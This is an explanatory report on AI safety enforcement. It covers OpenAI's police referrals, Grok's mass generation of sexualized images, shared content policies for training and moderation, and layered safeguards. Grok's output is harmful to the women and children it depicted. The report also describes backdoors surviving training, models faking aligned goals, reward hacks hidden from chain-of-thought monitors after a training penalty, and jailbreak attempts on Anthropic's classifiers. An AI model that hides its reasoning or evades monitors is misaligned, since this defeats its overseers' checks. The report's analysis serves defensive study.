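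Reporting users to the police also affects users who are never reported. After OpenAI disclosed that it sometimes does this, critics compared the practice to government surveillance, according to Futurism. A public defender worried about what it would mean for lawyers who use AI to sort through evidence. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear the police, it can't calm them down or direct them to help.

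These are good reasons for a high threshold, but they don't justify every version of one. Therapists also keep secrets, yet in California they can have a duty to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Requiring an attack to be imminent is a questionable way to keep referrals rare. The Tumbler Ridge attack was eight months away when OpenAI closed the account, so a reviewer who applied that requirement correctly would not have referred it. A credible but distant threat gives the police and mental health services more time to respond. It is unknown whether they would have used that time well in this case.

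### The risks of looking and of reporting

Monitoring conversations can also expose a company to legal risk. 정 describes a paradox in which a company that uses software and staff to look for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looked, because a court may treat it as controlling the danger. Most of the evidence against OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge suits exists because OpenAI monitored conversations. If courts punish companies for what their monitoring finds and ignore those that choose not to look, some companies will probably monitor less.

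Reporting has its own legal risks. 정 explains that no South Korean statute requires a private platform to report users who plan ordinary violent crimes. If the platform gives conversations to investigators, it may have to show that it met a privacy law's exception for urgent threats to life or physical safety. A company may therefore face a privacy claim if it reports a user and a negligence claim if it doesn't.

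정 thinks companies should keep monitoring, but should settle in advance how specific and immediate a threat must be, whether it must have an identifiable target, and who makes the final decision. They should also keep an unalterable record of each decision. Such a record would have been very useful in the Tumbler Ridge dispute, since the two sides disagree about who made the decision and why.

OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025 explains that reports of child sexual abuse in the United States have an established route through NCMEC, which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. For threats of violence, OpenAI sets its own threshold for referring cases to the authorities. It promised Canada direct points of contact with the police only after the attack, at the request of Canadian ministers.

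A law could set a common threshold for reporting and protect companies that report in good faith. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats, because only people who profit from the products now examine their safety systems. Omid (2026) reports in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has called for strong national safeguards. But a badly written law could make things worse. If it heavily punished missed threats but not mistaken reports, companies would have a strong incentive to send the police huge numbers of weak cases.

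### OpenAI's reply in October 2026

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or slightly more than two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also didn't say how many users or flagged accounts the referrals came from, which countries received them, or how many led to arrests.

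The figure of 200 referrals is hard to interpret without a baseline. If OpenAI made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, its practice has changed dramatically, but if it made 180, the new criteria have had little effect. It is also unclear whether the 200 referrals cover most of the serious threats on ChatGPT or a tiny share of them.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil. The farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian government. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty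 and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because the same message may look different if it answers a question or continues a story that the model started.

OpenAI also announced plans for ChatGPT to give all users less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained and used weapons, even if the information is elsewhere online. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

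The plan therefore covers both faults that the plaintiffs allege, but it has drawbacks. A historian or a school safety planner will lose some useful detail, because the limits on information about past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking. Ending a conversation may stop the model from encouraging someone, but it also leaves reviewers with less to read and removes a chance to talk the person down.

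OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports should cover how well the safeguards work and include relevant data, but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most informative figures would probably be the number of accounts that reached in-depth investigation, the share that OpenAI referred to the police, and what the police concluded about them. Even rough figures would help outsiders judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

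### Grok and the speed of image generation

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had eight months to change its decision. Enforcement can also fail because the harm happens in seconds. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Many were women who had just posted a picture of themselves, and some were children. Grok often posted the result publicly under the original photograph.

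The *New York Times* found that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated conservatively that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days beginning on 29 December. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

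The campaign group's total is higher partly because it covered more days and counted images of men and children as well as women. The group didn't examine users' prompts, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits of real photographs and how many Grok had generated from a description. Neither total is therefore a count of victims. But if only a tenth of the 3 million showed real people who hadn't consented, that would be 300,000 images in under two weeks.

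Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute. If a reviewer could check three images a minute, the company would need about 63 reviewers on duty at all times. With 40-hour weeks, that means roughly 265 full-time staff for one feature of one product, not allowing for breaks. Removing an image doesn't remove the copies others have saved, and a victim usually can't report an image until someone has seen it.

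Banning users would also have been slow, since many people could each make a few images before anyone reviewed their accounts. A refusal by the model, or a filter that checks each image before posting it, works as fast as the generator. These checks also work better for this harm than for threats of violence, because a sexualized picture of a real person who hasn't consented is harmful whoever requests it. The system doesn't have to predict what the user might do in eight months.

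X eventually restricted the feature. On 9 January 2026, it began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in replies on X, so fewer people could misuse the capability, but it remained in place. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualized images for 45 of their first 55 prompts, even though they had often warned it that the person didn't consent.

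Regulators moved quickly by their usual standards, but they acted only after the 11 days in which Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualized images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one of xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission followed with its own on 26 January.

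## Writing one content policy for training and enforcement

A company that trains its model to avoid harmful answers and also polices its users has to define "harmful" for both jobs. If two teams write separate definitions, the model may learn to give answers that the enforcement team treats as violations. Writing one policy for both jobs can address this, but users, models, raters and classifiers can't all work from the same document. The company has to rewrite the policy for each, and every rewrite can change what the rules mean.

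### One rule in four documents

Suppose a company decides that its chatbot should help people use painkillers safely but shouldn't help anyone overdose on purpose. Users read this rule in the usage policy. The model learns it from a specification or constitution, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The people who compare answers for RLHF get guidelines, and the classifier gets instructions or labelled examples. The four versions might look like this:

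| Document | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | Don't use this service to plan or encourage self-harm. |
| Model specification | Answer questions about medicine safety, including toxic doses. If the user may be at risk, leave out dangerous amounts, ask what has happened and give an emergency number. |
| Rater guidelines | Prefer safety information to a refusal. Mark an answer unsafe if it gives a lethal amount. |
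| Classifier instructions | Flag any conversation in which the user asks for a lethal amount or the answer gives one. |

All four are sensible, but they conflict when a nurse asks what amount would be lethal. She hasn't broken the usage policy, and the specification lets the model answer because nothing suggests she is at risk. But the raters would mark that answer unsafe, so training would discourage it, and the classifier would flag her even if the model refused. The classifier would miss a person at risk who asks only about the maximum safe dose, even if their earlier messages should have led the model to ask what had happened.

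Rater guidelines drift partly because they have to be short. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, explained why in a 2024 talk (reproduced in *Transcript* by Iyer, 2024). He said moderators can work from about five or six pages because nobody can apply a hundred-page document to a thousand decisions a day. They read the rules, then rely on a rough idea of them until a manager corrects them, so their decisions lag behind policy changes.

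The documents also change at different speeds. A company can edit its usage policy in an afternoon, but a conventional classifier needs new labels and retraining. If the company decided in March to let its chatbot discuss toxic doses with nurses, an old output classifier might still block those answers in June.

IBM researchers have tried to prevent this by putting the rule in a single file. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe a format that lists what a reply can't contain, what it may contain and how the model should decline. For painkillers, the first list might include lethal amounts and the second the maximum daily dose. Software uses the file to generate training examples, test the model and check its replies in use. Each file has a version number, which helped IBM track which definitions had produced which datasets. This approach should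 prevent a lot of accidental drift, but it doesn't make the rule easier to apply to a user whose situation is unknown.

### Data that can train a chatbot and a moderator

The two jobs can also share labelled examples. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset that a group at Peking University built for this purpose. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the answers in the same two steps as for Safe RLHF. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged each answer together with its question, so a question about shoplifting followed by a warning about the law could count as safe, though a filter that read only the question might have rejected it.

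The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, or about three labels each. It also has 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. The safety labels can train a moderation model, and together with the harmlessness rankings they can train the cost model that Safe RLHF uses to penalize harmful answers.

The researchers tested both uses on an earlier version with about 30,000 pairs. The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of answers as safe or unsafe, but it picked the less harmful of two answers only 74.4% of the time. The researchers then used it to fine-tune Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's in 85.6% of comparisons for helpfulness and 82.6% for harmlessness.

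The team also tried replacing the cost model with 14 moderation classifiers, one for each category. Even with the better of two ways of combining their scores, the new model won only 74.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 64.5% for harmlessness. Moderation labels are therefore useful for training but don't fully replace rankings. When two answers are both unsafe, yes-or-no labels don't show whether one is much worse.

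*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the group's next dataset, contains safety labels for 265,000 pairs and 166,800 comparisons, produced by human annotators and AI together. It covers 19 categories of harm and adds three levels of severity. People can recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm needs professionals or the government to step in and can include a death. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response.

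By these definitions, one person's suicide is moderate, while a leak of millions of health records is severe. That may suit research on large-scale misuse, but it would be a bad way to order a review queue, because reviewers would see the leak before a case where someone was in immediate danger. A company that uses the same labels for training and enforcement has to check that its definition of "severe" suits both.

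The moderation model trained on this data found 94% of unsafe pairs, with a false-positive rate of 7.65%, but recognized only 64% of severe cases as severe. Roughly half the pairs in the dataset are unsafe. If only one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 1% of the conversations the model flagged would be harmful.

The comparisons worked well for alignment training. When the researchers fine-tuned three small models with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the fine-tuned versions beat the originals on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons. With a single overall ranking, they did so in 86.1% to 88.6%.

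### Sending flagged answers back to training

A fixed dataset gets less useful as people find new ways to obtain harmful answers, so companies also learn from their own services. Anthropic said in August 2025 that when tests or classifiers turn up harmful outputs, its Safeguards team can work with the people who fine-tune Claude to update the reward models used in training. They can also adjust the system prompt of a model already in use.

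Suppose reviewers find that a chatbot has told users who had mentioned feeling hopeless which doses are toxic. The company could add a warning to the system prompt that day, and also collect comparisons of responses to train the next model to answer better. Outside experts can contribute too. Anthropic passes advice on self-harm from ThroughLine, which specializes in online crisis support, to its training team so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to discuss the subject.

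A loop like this can make a model too cautious if it relies only on flags for harm. Suppose 1,000 conversations about painkillers include 10 dangerous answers and 100 needless refusals. A harm classifier might catch nine of the dangerous answers, but it isn't designed to flag refusals. The training team would then see only cases of too little caution, although needless refusals were ten times as common as dangerous answers. To correct for this, the company also has to review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

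### Clinicians and sensitive conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company uses one set of definitions both to train its model and to measure the model's behavior before and after launch. The definitions, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, cover conversations about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They set out the features of these conversations and what good and bad replies look like.

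More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the research. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the model's replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI also made its Model Spec more explicit that the model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming delusions and pay more attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

| Subject | Users with possible signs in a given week | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Compliant answers in automated tests, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 |
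|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These shares are small, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that April, so the 0.15% for suicide would be 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change a great deal because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The suicide figure counts only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out anyone who asked the painkiller question without explaining why.

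OpenAI also estimated that in real traffic, answers that fell short of its taxonomies became 65% less common for the first two subjects and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. Gains appeared larger in the automated tests for two of the three subjects. For severe mental illness, the share of non-compliant answers in those tests fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers.

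If anything, the clinicians should have found a larger improvement than the automated tests did, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. The two evaluations may have used different conversations, which could explain part of the difference. The automated tests also graded the model against the taxonomies that had guided its training, so they probably overstate how much better a clinician would find it.

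The clinicians also disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Whoever writes a taxonomy has to settle these disagreements, and the model is then trained and tested as if the chosen view were correct.

### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, so it adapts slowly when the policy changes.

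The open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the written policy as input, along with the text it has to judge. It reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. If a company decides that nurses may ask about toxic doses, it can add that exception to the policy, and the model will use it in the next conversation.

OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the real risks. It also teaches its reasoning models the safety policies directly, through deliberative alignment. The chatbot and the classifier can now work from much the same text, which removes one of the main causes of drift.

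However, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses a small, fast classifier to find the relevant conversations and sends only those to Safety Reasoner.

The company Zentropi built a cheaper model that reads a policy and answers with a single token, 0 or 1, in under a fifth of a second. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained it on policies that contradict each other. For example, one hate speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The same post can then break one policy and comply with the other, so the model has to use the policy to get both right and can't rely on learning what hate speech usually looks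 like.

This works only if the policies are clear. To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each policy in different words, then labelled the same posts under both versions. When the labels differed, people examined the post and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels closely matched. A company could run the same test on its rater guidelines and classifier instructions, which would quickly reveal the conflict over the nurse.

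CoPE has 9 billion parameters, about 1% as many as the largest models. On policies and posts held back from training, it got an F1 score of 91% for hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o. Both scored 88% for self-harm. CoPE scored lower for harassment, at 73%, while GPT-4o scored 30%. Most of these tests used the researchers' own policies and labels, but on an outside test of hate speech the two models tied at 84%.

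CoPE's training policies cover only what a text explicitly contains. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that depend on an author's intentions because people disagree too much about them. That was sensible for training a classifier, but it excludes the most important part of the painkiller rule. CoPE could learn to recognize a request for a lethal amount, but not to infer why someone made it.

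Newer models can read longer policies but may still misapply them. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the successor to CoPE, can take in 256,000 tokens, or several hundred pages. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and five policy-reading classifiers and found that they "remain far from reliable". They had particular trouble when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. The painkiller rule has this kind of dependency, because whether the model may state a dangerous amount depends on a separate judgement about risk.

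### Reinforcement learning for moderators

Companies can also train moderation models with the methods they use to train chatbots. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Meta that did this for three kinds of policy violation. The model read a policy and some content, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts.

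Reinforcement learning is attractive mainly because it needs far fewer labels than supervised fine-tuning. With a few hundred examples, it often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Labels are scarce because expert reviewers at Meta take a couple of months to train, after which they produce only a few hundred labels a week.

On one task, the researchers cut the number of training examples further by having a model judge each of 677 examples six times and keeping only the 61 on which its verdicts varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set. They describe this as up to 100 times more efficient than supervised fine-tuning, but that figure comes from one task and may not hold for others.

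The method also had a problem familiar from RLHF. When the reward depended mainly on the verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content. Factual errors appeared to become rarer only because the shorter explanations contained fewer facts to get wrong. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand kept the explanations orderly, but the model then made up plausible reasons that the policy didn't support. That could be a serious problem in an appeal, since a reviewer might trust a well-written explanation that had little to do with the rule.

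Liu and colleagues reduced these problems by also rewarding a suitable length, the right format and sound reasoning, which another model checked against a list of criteria. On one task, this raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. The models also tended to be extremely confident whether they were right or wrong, which made it hard to choose a threshold for flagging. When the model reconsidered its first verdict, the share of violations it could catch at 90% precision on another task rose from 5% to 59%.

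### Meta's chatbot standards

All these methods help a company apply its policy more faithfully, which is good only if the policy is right. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should accept from chatbots when building and training the company's AI products. According to Global News, which carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

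If a company applied that rule perfectly, raters would accept a romantic reply to a child, and the reward model would learn to give it an acceptable score. A classifier given the same standards would let the reply through, and an audit comparing the classifier's decisions with the standards would find no mistakes. Reuters didn't report whether Meta had trained any model on these passages, so it is unclear how much they affected its chatbots.

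A test for unclear wording wouldn't necessarily have caught the error either, because a clear rule can still be terrible. Chakrabarti and colleagues say their training method doesn't depend on whether a policy is wise. Comparing Meta's documents with each other might have helped more. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were wrong and conflicted with the company's policies, which banned content that sexualizes children. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that the standards repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to children, although Meta supposedly barred children from its platforms.

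Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) covers a later change that stopped the chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers. Other parts of the standards stayed in place at first, including one that allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled by this and told Reuters that a company letting a user post something troubling is different from the company producing it. Her distinction is a good reason not to copy a social network's rules into a model specification. A company might tolerate a post for the sake of its users' free speech, but that argument is much weaker when its own product writes the text.

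### Disagreement and the people who label

Even a good policy depends on people to apply it, and they often disagree. BeaverTails' crowdworkers agreed on whether a question-answer pair was safe about 82% of the time, but on which answer was less harmful only 61% of the time. Willner said that when twelve Facebook employees with a year's experience of reporting child abuse images independently sorted the same set, they agreed on which to report only about 40% of the time.

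Some disagreements come from unclear rules. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, the rules included a ban on anything else "sexually explicit", and moderators took down photos of people kissing and holding hands. Better wording could have prevented that, but it would help less when two clinicians understand a rule and still disagree about what would help a patient. If a company keeps rewriting its guidelines until everyone agrees, they may become easy to apply but worse for some users.

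Alignment training and moderation both rely heavily on contractors who read or view disturbing material for hours. Willner described moderation as badly paid, traumatic and often very dull. Workers must also apply moral rules they may not share. People leave when they find better work, and even Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety staff stayed only about nine months on average. High turnover makes the labels worse because the company is always training beginners. Willner now works at Zentropi, so he has an interest in replacing human moderators with software, but his account fits the earlier evidence that labelling harmful text often damages workers' mental health.

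Annotators can be given better pay and hours, though the work still exposes them to harmful material. Ji, Hong and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, who worked eight hours a day with weekends off. They earned an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage.

Policy-reading classifiers and reinforcement learning could spare many people this work. Zentropi's researchers limited their hand-checking mainly to posts that got different labels under two wordings of a policy, and Meta got its best results on one task with just 61 examples. But these are the hard cases, so the remaining workers would have fewer easy decisions between the difficult ones. If a company still measured them by decisions per hour, it would be asking them to rush the judgements that train both its chatbot and its classifiers.

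## How much protection two imperfect layers give

Writing one policy for both training and enforcement keeps the model and the classifiers from contradicting each other, but it also lets one mistake in the policy affect both. This is a serious drawback because the argument for having several layers of safeguards depends on the layers making different mistakes.

Every layer misses some harmful requests, but different layers miss different ones, so few get past all of them. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that almost every safety-critical industry works this way.

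Few people dispute that every layer misses some harmful outputs. Dung and Mai quote the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". The claim that the layers miss different outputs is much less certain.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

If a model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and its output filter misses 10% of harmful answers, the two layers together miss 1%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 100 and the filter stops 90 of those answers, so 10 reach users.

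This assumes that the filter does as well on the 100 requests that got past the model as it would have done on the other 900. It will probably do worse, because a request often gets past a model by looking innocent, and it may look just as innocent to a filter.

A simple formula allows for this. Let q be the share of harmful requests that each layer misses, and let c be the share of those misses that have a common cause, which makes both layers fail at once. If the remaining misses are independent, the share of harmful requests that pass both layers is

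cq + ((1 − c)q)²

The term cq covers the common-cause failures. The squared term covers requests that pass both layers because each happened to fail for its own reasons. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the terms are 0.03 and 0.0049, for a total of about 3.5%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Harmful requests that pass both layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
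| 100% | 10.0% |

When c is 0.3, the common cause accounts for 3 of the 3.5 percentage points, so improving each layer separately doesn't help much. Halving the independent failures in both layers would reduce the total only to 3.1%, whereas halving the common-cause failures would reduce it to 2.0%. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would leave the total just above 3%.

A fairly poor second layer can therefore protect more than a good one if its failures are less correlated with the first layer's. If the filter missed 20% of harmful answers but its misses were independent of the model's, only 2% of harmful requests would pass both. In a more extreme example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

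Layers can also fail together without sharing a design flaw, because some requests are harder to judge. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are blatant and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are ambiguous and each layer misses 91% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but about 8.3% of harmful requests pass both, even if the layers' errors are independent within each group. The painkiller question belongs in the ambiguous group, and a second layer that checks the same text has no more information about who wrote it.

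### Why averages flatter the system

An average miss rate describes requests that don't target the system's weaknesses, but attackers look for those weaknesses. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance of passing both layers, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Even at 1% per attempt, the chance would be about 63%. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they can learn from attempts that nearly worked.

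Closing accounts helps here, although it doesn't block any single answer. If the company closed the attacker's account after ten attempts, the chance of at least one success, at 3.5% per attempt, would fall from 97% to about 30%, at least until the attacker opened another account.

A successful attacker can also reuse the method or publish it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. Once a universal jailbreak is public, the system's average miss rate is almost useless for predicting how often people who copy the jailbreak will succeed. Two more useful measures are how long skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak and how quickly the company can fix it.

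### One policy, one dataset, one model

The most obvious reason both layers would fail together is a bad policy. For example, a model and a filter that both followed Meta's 2025 chatbot standards would have accepted the same romantic reply to a child. People who judge answers but haven't read the policy, like the outside reviewers who tested OpenAI's safe completions, are more likely to notice such a mistake.

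Shared data can have the same effect. Suppose the people labelling answers about painkillers don't know that a certain dose is dangerous for a small child, and they label an answer that recommends it as safe. A reward model trained on their labels will favour the answer, and a classifier trained on the same labels will let it through. Companies that share labels to save money could still have different people label the data for at least one layer.

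Many companies also build their classifiers from the models they sell. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its gpt-oss models, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. Anthropic makes many of its classifiers from versions of Claude. If a family of models learned a language poorly in pretraining, a chatbot and a classifier built from that family may both misread a request written in that language.

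Outsiders would find it hard to estimate c for any real system. A company could estimate it by running each layer separately on a sample of harmful requests and counting how often both fail on the same request. The sample would need to include attacks as well as ordinary harmful requests, because the overlap may be quite different for each.

### A model that checks itself

When Claude assesses the safety of its own conversation, the same model serves as both layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this has a major advantage, because the assessments improve whenever the model does. A company with a separate, smaller classifier has to keep upgrading it as people find more complicated ways to misuse the chatbot. The researchers present self-assessment as an addition to Anthropic's other safeguards. Several earlier research groups had also tried having a model monitor itself.

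The software engineer O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment creates a circular dependency. A small moderation model may understand a conversation less well, but it is separate from the model that the attacker has just persuaded to cooperate. Self-assessment works against such an attacker only if the instruction to reflect undoes that persuasion. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse spread over many messages, and fixed controls "that the model cannot talk itself out of".

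A separate classifier is only partly independent of the model it protects, because it usually has to read the attacker's text too. But it has different parameters and training data, so there is some chance it will react differently to that text.

The 78% agreement between Claude's assessments and a stronger classifier doesn't settle the dispute, because the value of self-assessment as a second layer depends on the share of harmful conversations it catches when Claude has complied. If Claude refuses in 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations and complies in 100, and self-assessment catches 780 of the 1,000, those 780 could all be refusals, which would make it nearly useless against harmful answers. They could also include all 100 harmful answers, which would make it excellent.

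Anthropic has some evidence for its position. Self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods missed, so it can't share all of their weaknesses. It is therefore worth having as an extra check, but removing the separate classifiers because of this evidence would be risky.

### Training methods that fail together

A company might hope to get several layers of protection from alignment training alone by combining RLHF with newer methods. To assess whether this would work, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

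By their assessment, RLHF is vulnerable to five of the seven:

- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training, such as training to write insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing one.
- A model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lessons for new situations.

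RLHF with a language model as the rater, the method behind Constitutional AI, has the same five weaknesses plus a sixth, that the rater and the trained model might collude. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, also has all six. Dung and Mai think the three methods share weaknesses because they all adjust a pretrained model in much the same way and rely on judging being easier than doing.

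They also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and co-authors tried to remove a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and training against attacks failed to remove it, even in combination.

Techniques that work differently from RLHF shared fewer of its weaknesses. Representation engineering, which changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty, had only two of the seven weaknesses. However, one of the two, drawing the wrong lessons from training, affected six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from existing methods over one that fails less often but in the same conditions.

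These are Dung and Mai's judgements about catastrophic risks from very capable systems, and they call their analysis exploratory. Nobody has measured how often each failure mode occurs, so counting them doesn't give a value for c. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and enforcement, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because they are so different. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to count three rounds of similar training as three layers. A filter or an account ban can still work when training has taught a model the wrong behavior, if a person or an automated system recognizes the harmful output.

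### When training spoils a monitor

Training can also give two layers a common cause of failure. A person or another model can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, but this works as a layer only while the model writes down what it is doing.

In October 2026, Google disclosed a training error that weakened this kind of check. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

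Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, even though the reasoning used 61% fewer terms related to such hacking. Anyone tracking only those terms would have thought the training was a great success. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

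A monitor that relied only on open admissions would therefore have gone from missing about one hack in nine to missing more than one in three. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

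The run concerned shortcuts on tasks, not harmful content, so it doesn't show that chatbots learn to hide harmful answers from filters. But something similar could happen if a company used a classifier's scores as a training reward and then checked the finished model with the same classifier. Training would favour answers the classifier passes, including harmful ones it passes by mistake. Anthropic already updates reward models using outputs flagged by its evaluation and detection processes, which is a sensible way to fix known problems. A company that does this should keep at least one detector out of training, so that it has a check the model hasn't learned to satisfy.

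### What defenders have measured

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, already described trained refusals alongside usage policies and monitoring. The most detailed tests of such a combination since then come from Anthropic and concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to filter users' input to Claude and another to filter Claude's output. The researchers wrote a constitution that listed restricted subjects, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A model trained only to be helpful then wrote example questions and answers for both lists, and the researchers trained the classifiers on these examples. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

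Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some extracted harmful information. One report at first looked like a complete success, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the text.

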